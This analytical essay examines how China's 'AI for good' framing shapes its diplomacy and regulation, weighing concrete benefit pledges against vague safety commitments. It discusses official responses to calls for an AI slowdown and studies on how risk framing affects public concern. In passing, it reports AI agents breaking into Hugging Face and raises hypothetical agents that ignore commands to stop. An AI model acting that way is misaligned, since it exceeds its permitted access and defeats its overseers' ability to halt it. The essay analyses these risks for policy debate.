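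Length is also a poor guide to importance. A medicine leaflet may have a page on what the pills cure and one line on the drink that makes them deadly. A count can show that Xi mentioned loss of control and spoke at length about growth, but not what he believes or which sentences officials will act on. It also can't show that the emphasis on benefit made him say less about risk, because nobody knows how much he would have said about risk without the slogan.

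The difference in precision between Xi's promises of social benefit and his safety commitments is more telling. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. He promised centers for applying AI with six international groupings, including the African Union and the League of Arab States. He also promised 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI weather warning system. None of his safety commitments has a number, a deadline or a named body responsible for it.

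For storm warnings, Xi named a system, MAZU, and a number of countries, but for AI he asked only in general terms for "early warning and emergency response systems". In five years anyone will be able to check whether 30 countries have MAZU. The promise to keep refining measures against loss of control will be harder to check, because a government could keep it by making almost any change to those measures.

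The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs described a workshop at Peking University from 7 to 12 September as a prompt first step toward the 5,000 training places.

The occasion explains part of the contrast. Xi was a host announcing gifts, which are easy to count, and China's safety work at home has its own documents. But he could have announced gifts that included safety, such as places for foreign inspectors to learn how to test models for dangerous abilities, or a hotline for 30 countries to report AI accidents.

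The plan that China's economic planners and other departments issued the same day similarly gives AI security less room than development, though it calls for stronger cooperation on security. Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists eight areas of action. Five are about supplying AI or the means to build and use it: data, computing power, ecosystems, industrial applications and talent. The other three are rules and standards, governance, and ethics.

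State media then emphasized different parts of the speech. On the day Xi gave it, the Korean service of China Radio International gave his demand for human control its own headline. A month later, People's Daily returned to the speech in a series on how Xi's concerns are turning into results, and highlighted his remarks on helping poorer countries and avoiding a "new historical injustice".

### Two answers in September

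Xi chose his own subject in July, but in September Chinese officials had to respond after Americans raised the subject of AI risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September calling on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, backed him.

According to *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, a report on the Chinese response in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, in the essay Amodei made a slowdown conditional on a wider American lead over Chinese AI. To widen that lead, he proposed banning sales of high-performance chips to China and stopping Chinese companies from "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the outputs. He also wanted the two countries to discuss cooperation on AI safety.

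The Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered questions about the slowdown on 14 September and again on 15 September.

| | 14 September | 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The calls to slow down, and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security | The calls to slow down, and how China assesses the risks of AI |
| "For good" | A goal for all parties, next to openness and shared benefit | A commitment that matters more as AI speeds up |
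| Danger named | Threat narratives, confrontation, vicious competition | AI getting out of control, abuse and misuse |
| Remedy | Joint development | Better regulation, prompt safeguards, cooperation through the UN |

The 14 September answer looks like the third kind of redirection. When asked about slowing down a dangerous technology, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied that AI concerns the common wellbeing of humanity and that everyone should promote its development "for good" (向善). Guo added that spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事) served nobody's interests.

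But he did not say which threat he meant. He rejected 各种威胁叙事, "all kinds of threat narratives", which could mean the idea that AI is a threat, that China is one, or both. Global Times kept "threat narratives" in English. Reuters, in a report carried by the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia, used "fearmongering", which suggests to readers that he meant fear of AI. Vesti, a Bulgarian news site, mentioned AI explicitly in its headline, which said that scaring people with AI helps nobody.

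The question supports the milder reading because it ended with the claim about American security. Zhu Feida, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, told Lianhe Zaobao that China takes the safety risks of models seriously but objects when outsiders treat Chinese AI as the threat. His view fits the events of the day Guo warned against threat narratives. TC260 released Framework 3.0 that same day, and it covers dangers like those that worried Amodei. According to Lianhe Zaobao, he was concerned about AI's growing ability to improve itself and the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The framework's preface mentions self-improving AI, and its main text includes a very similar break-in.

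A day later, when a reporter asked directly about risk, Guo gave a different answer and called for prompt safeguards. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also reports that he acknowledged AI's inherent and secondary risks and pointed to the new Framework. He again spoke of AI "for good".

Both answers use the phrase "for good", so it can't explain the difference between them. The simplest explanation is that the question changed, though the ministry may also have wanted to correct the impression its first answer left abroad. On this evidence, "for good" is as compatible with refusing to discuss a danger as with listing measures against it.

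Neither answer addressed Amodei's main proposal. On 15 September Guo accepted that AI was developing at an "incredible speed", but he proposed better regulation rather than slower development. He also objected that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. This is a reasonable complaint about who decides. It would apply to a slowdown that three American companies arranged among themselves, but not to one that governments, including China's, negotiated. Guo did not say whether China would accept a negotiated slowdown.

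Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, makes a similar distinction in Lianhe Zaobao. He says the two sides agree that safety is necessary but disagree about how it relates to development and who defines the rules. He thinks measures such as chip controls can have legitimate security reasons, but become competition policy once they are judged by whether they delay Chinese progress. He suggests starting with a few risks that both countries want to avoid and can verify.

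President Trump dismissed the American warnings most bluntly, while Guo did not deny that the dangers were real. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the day before Guo's first answer, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for promoting scenarios that would never happen and said that the United States had to beat China.

### When the danger is American

Chinese state and Party newspapers were harsher than the ministry. Channel NewsAsia quotes a China Daily editorial that called the American proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared them to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing its guest list. Global Times called the slowdown a "Cold War playbook" against China. Two days later it added that Amodei wanted to protect his company's market position.

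These editorials change the subject to rivalry, not to social benefit. They discuss why Amodei wants a slowdown, which is a reasonable question given the export controls in his essay, but he could benefit from a slowdown and still be right that one is needed.

The Global Times editorial does mention loss of control, as an argument for including China. Shutting China out of AI innovation, the newspaper wrote, would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control". That claim could be right, since Chinese laboratories that aren't warned about a dangerous method might repeat it. China Daily made the related point that a global safety framework "that excludes China is not quite global". Both arguments make more sense if the danger is large.

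Chinese officials have also raised the danger themselves when an American institution was the cause. In March 2026, after reports that the US Department of War wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI, a Chinese defense spokesperson said that "human primacy" must apply to military AI and that weapons must stay under human control to avoid "technological runaway" (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). Here, the human-primacy reading of "people-centered" led directly to a call for limits on military AI.

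The limit also applies to China's own weapons, if anyone holds China to it. An official who invokes human control only against foreign armies still puts the principle on record. But doing so requires no concession from China, so the statement is weak evidence of what China would give up for safety.

### The capacity-building plan

The AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All is the main program behind China's talk of shared benefit. China announced it on 25 September 2024 at a meeting it co-hosted with Zambia at the UN in New York. "Capacity-building" means helping countries get the people, equipment and skills they need to use AI and develop their own.

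The English name suggests a closer tie to the slogan than the Chinese name does. China's Foreign Ministry's *【双语】外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference (2024年9月26日)* (2024), a bilingual transcript, gives the Chinese name as 人工智能能力建设普惠计划, which contains 普惠 ("benefit shared by all") but not 向善. A count of "for good" in English translations will therefore include some passages that are only about access.

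Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, gave the clearest account of the danger the plan is meant to avert. He was speaking at the September workshop, which representatives of 37 countries attended. Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026) reports his warning that AI could make "the rich richer and the strong stronger", and that conflict and instability would grow if a few countries and companies monopolized it.

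Liu warns of a serious harm, war, but the cause he gives is unequal access, which putting more AI in more places would remove. If an AI system is itself dangerous, spreading it may make things worse. Liu did add that capacity-building is not only about development, because every country also has to improve its ability to govern AI. A country that learned to test models before using them in its hospitals would gain in both development and governance.

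In October 2026 China published a progress report on the plan at the Global Governance Forum, a new event in Xiong'an, near Beijing. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the report as a review of two years of results, practical experience and "vivid cases". When a reporter asked Guo about the report and the role of capacity-building in global governance, he talked about digital sovereignty, a stronger voice for developing countries, and AI that solves real problems. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) does not report him mentioning loss of control or catastrophe.

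This is a minor omission. A report on training programs doesn't have to discuss superintelligence, but some of the material on loss of control belongs in a capacity-building program, because governments that are learning to deploy agents need to know how to limit an agent's permissions and shut it down.

The forum as a whole did address risk. At the opening, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that countries should uphold the people-centered idea "for the positive and for good", agree soon on a framework for governance, and ensure that AI is under human control and benefits the people. He put the slogan, control and benefit in one sentence, but the spokesperson who discussed the report three days after the forum opened mentioned only the benefit.

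### From social good to public order

China barely mentions public order when it addresses other countries about AI, but public order is prominent in its domestic rules. Content, meaning what AI systems generate and display, connects social good with order.

The CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold the Party's twelve "core socialist values", one of which is harmony (和谐). They forbid content that incites subversion or harms national unity or social stability. Another article encourages companies to generate positive, healthy content that is 向上向善 ("for the positive and for good"), the same four characters that Xi used in Shanghai three years later.

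The reasoning behind this can be set out in four steps:

1. AI should do good for society.
2. Content that disturbs society does it harm.
3. The authorities decide what disturbs society.
4. An AI service that is "for good" therefore refuses to produce what the authorities forbid.

Few people would object to the second step if it concerned a fake earthquake warning. The third step changes the meaning of the others, because officials who decide alone can treat criticism of themselves as a disturbance, and "good" then means what those officials judge to be good.

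Chinese internet users noticed the same move long before chatbots. After the Party made the harmonious society a goal, they began to say that a deleted post "had been harmonized" (被和谐). To get the joke past the filters, they wrote 河蟹, "river crab", which sounds nearly the same as "harmony". In November 2010, supporters of the artist Ai Weiwei ate river crabs at his Shanghai studio, which the authorities had ordered him to demolish. These critics objected to officials using the word "harmony" to mean silence, not to harmony as an ideal.

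Some of the effects of content control on catastrophic risk are good. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to organize a protest can also stop it from explaining how to culture anthrax. The CAC has experience making companies test and register their systems, and it could add tests for dangerous capabilities.

The framing's first drawback is the incentives it creates. For example, a company with twenty safety testers might lose its registration if its chatbot gives a forbidden political answer, but face no definite penalty if a research agent ignores a command to stop. A sensible manager would assign most of the testers to political answers, so the company would work hard on *anquan* but learn little about loss of control.

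A focus on social order may also discourage warnings about AI. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had told colleagues about a cluster of cases of a new disease, and accused him of disturbing social order. They withdrew the reprimand after he died of COVID-19. An engineer who finds that a popular model can help people make pathogens might fear the same treatment. Chinese authorities allow general discussion of AI catastrophe, and publish some of it themselves, but that doesn't assure people that they can safely disclose an embarrassing fact about a particular product.

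State security officials combine the two kinds of danger. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, according to Channel NewsAsia. Vesti reports that he also connected uncontrolled misuse of AI with political security and ideological stability. This puts an attack on a power grid and an unwelcome opinion in the same category, which brings the danger to the grid to the attention of a powerful ministry but also treats the opinion as an attack.

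Vesti thinks Chinese leaders treat security regulation at home and the race abroad as entirely separate. If so, the slogan directs foreign governments' attention to social benefit and Chinese companies' attention to order. Some binding rules at home serve purposes other than political order. The rules on human-like AI services, for example, protect lonely users. But neither foreign governments nor Chinese companies hear much about catastrophic risk unless someone asks.

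### In defense of talking about benefit

Poorer countries have urgent needs, and their governments would find it strange if China offered them only warnings about superintelligence. In a 2025 report to the General Assembly, the UN Secretary-General wrote that countries without the capacity to build and use AI could end up only consuming technology that others designed or supplying resources for it. Ajker Patrika, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reports that the World Bank found about a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity and more than two thirds lack reliable internet.

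Some countries have accepted China's offer. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that the agreement commits the signatories to a "people-centered approach" and that no major Western economy joined.

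Some see the offer as a bid for influence. China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026) records that the state broadcaster CCTV put this charge to the ministry on the same day and mentioned The Economist's claim that China's open-source AI is a trap. The offer can serve China's interests and still help its recipients, so the charge does not make their needs less real.

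The needs explain why Chinese diplomats talk so much about benefit, but not why the safety commitments are vague, because meeting those needs rarely conflicts with safety. The World Bank recommends "small AI" for developing countries, meaning specialized models that work in local languages on an ordinary phone with a weak connection. Its example is Indian farmers who need advice about their soil. A strict limit on the most capable models would take nothing away from those farmers. They would also have as much to lose as anyone if an engineered pathogen spread, and their hospitals would probably be worse.

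A statement by APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies that includes China and the United States, shows that a diplomatic text can promote both benefit and safety. The statement, from a forum that China hosted in Chengdu in July 2026, encouraged "safety-first" (安全优先) development of AI, innovation that responds to risks and benefits people, and support for open-source models with strong safeguards (APEC, 2026). "Safety-first" is a clearer ranking than the one in Framework 3.0, where innovation is the "first priority". But the statement only "encourages" this approach, and it doesn't specify what safety should take priority over.

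Western companies also promote AI's benefits. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Amodei himself published a long essay in 2024 on how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. The UN's use of "AI for good" puts no more emphasis on catastrophe than China's does. The contents page of ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact Interim Report 2026* (2026) is a list of uses such as long-term care, farm data for Africa and digital pharmacies.

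So hopeful talk is not unique to China. The comparison is a reason to excuse the talk, but it doesn't answer the question of limits. A company that promises cures can also publish the test result at which it would stop, as some American companies have done, though loosely. Hopeful talk becomes a substitute for safety when it comes without any limit of this kind.

### Whether concern runs out

People who say the framing redirects attention assume that attention is scarce, so that talk about one thing leaves less for another. Western critics of the AI safety movement apply the same assumption in the opposite direction when they say that talk of extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

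Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that claim with three online experiments on 10,800 people.

| | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| Study 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States, 1,500 in Britain |
| Study 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years,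 and how much they would matter. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 that concern rose by 0.18 points. In every group of Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

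One result does suggest that the existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In Study 2, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for the many hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). In the larger Study 3, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. A weak distraction effect therefore remains possible, but the evidence is against a strong one.

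The charge against the Chinese slogan is the reverse, that talk of benefit distracts people from catastrophe. The group that read about benefits could have helped to test this, but the article's main text gives no estimate of how those headlines changed concern about existential risk. The finding makes the charge somewhat less likely, because it suggests that people can take on a new worry without dropping an old one. But reassurance may work differently, since someone who has just read about cures could feel less afraid in general.

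The participants were also members of the American and British public who saw a few headlines once. Chinese officials have worked with the slogan for years, and they give attention to a problem by assigning it staff, budgets and deadlines. A regulator can worry about both political content and runaway agents and still have only one team of inspectors for both.

Public concern can still be useful, and near-term subjects may arouse more of it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure for AI governance, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships and mental health.

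That gives some support to a people-centered approach to AI risk, since it starts from harms that people can picture in their own lives. But the messages that worked were about harm, whereas most Chinese speeches on AI safety are about clinics, training and growth. Public pressure over jobs might also lead to a law on jobs without any rules on shutting down AI systems. To test the framing directly, researchers could give Chinese readers one of two versions of an article on AI agents, one with a passage on "AI for good" and one without, and then ask whether the government should hold back a profitable agent that sometimes ignores commands to stop.
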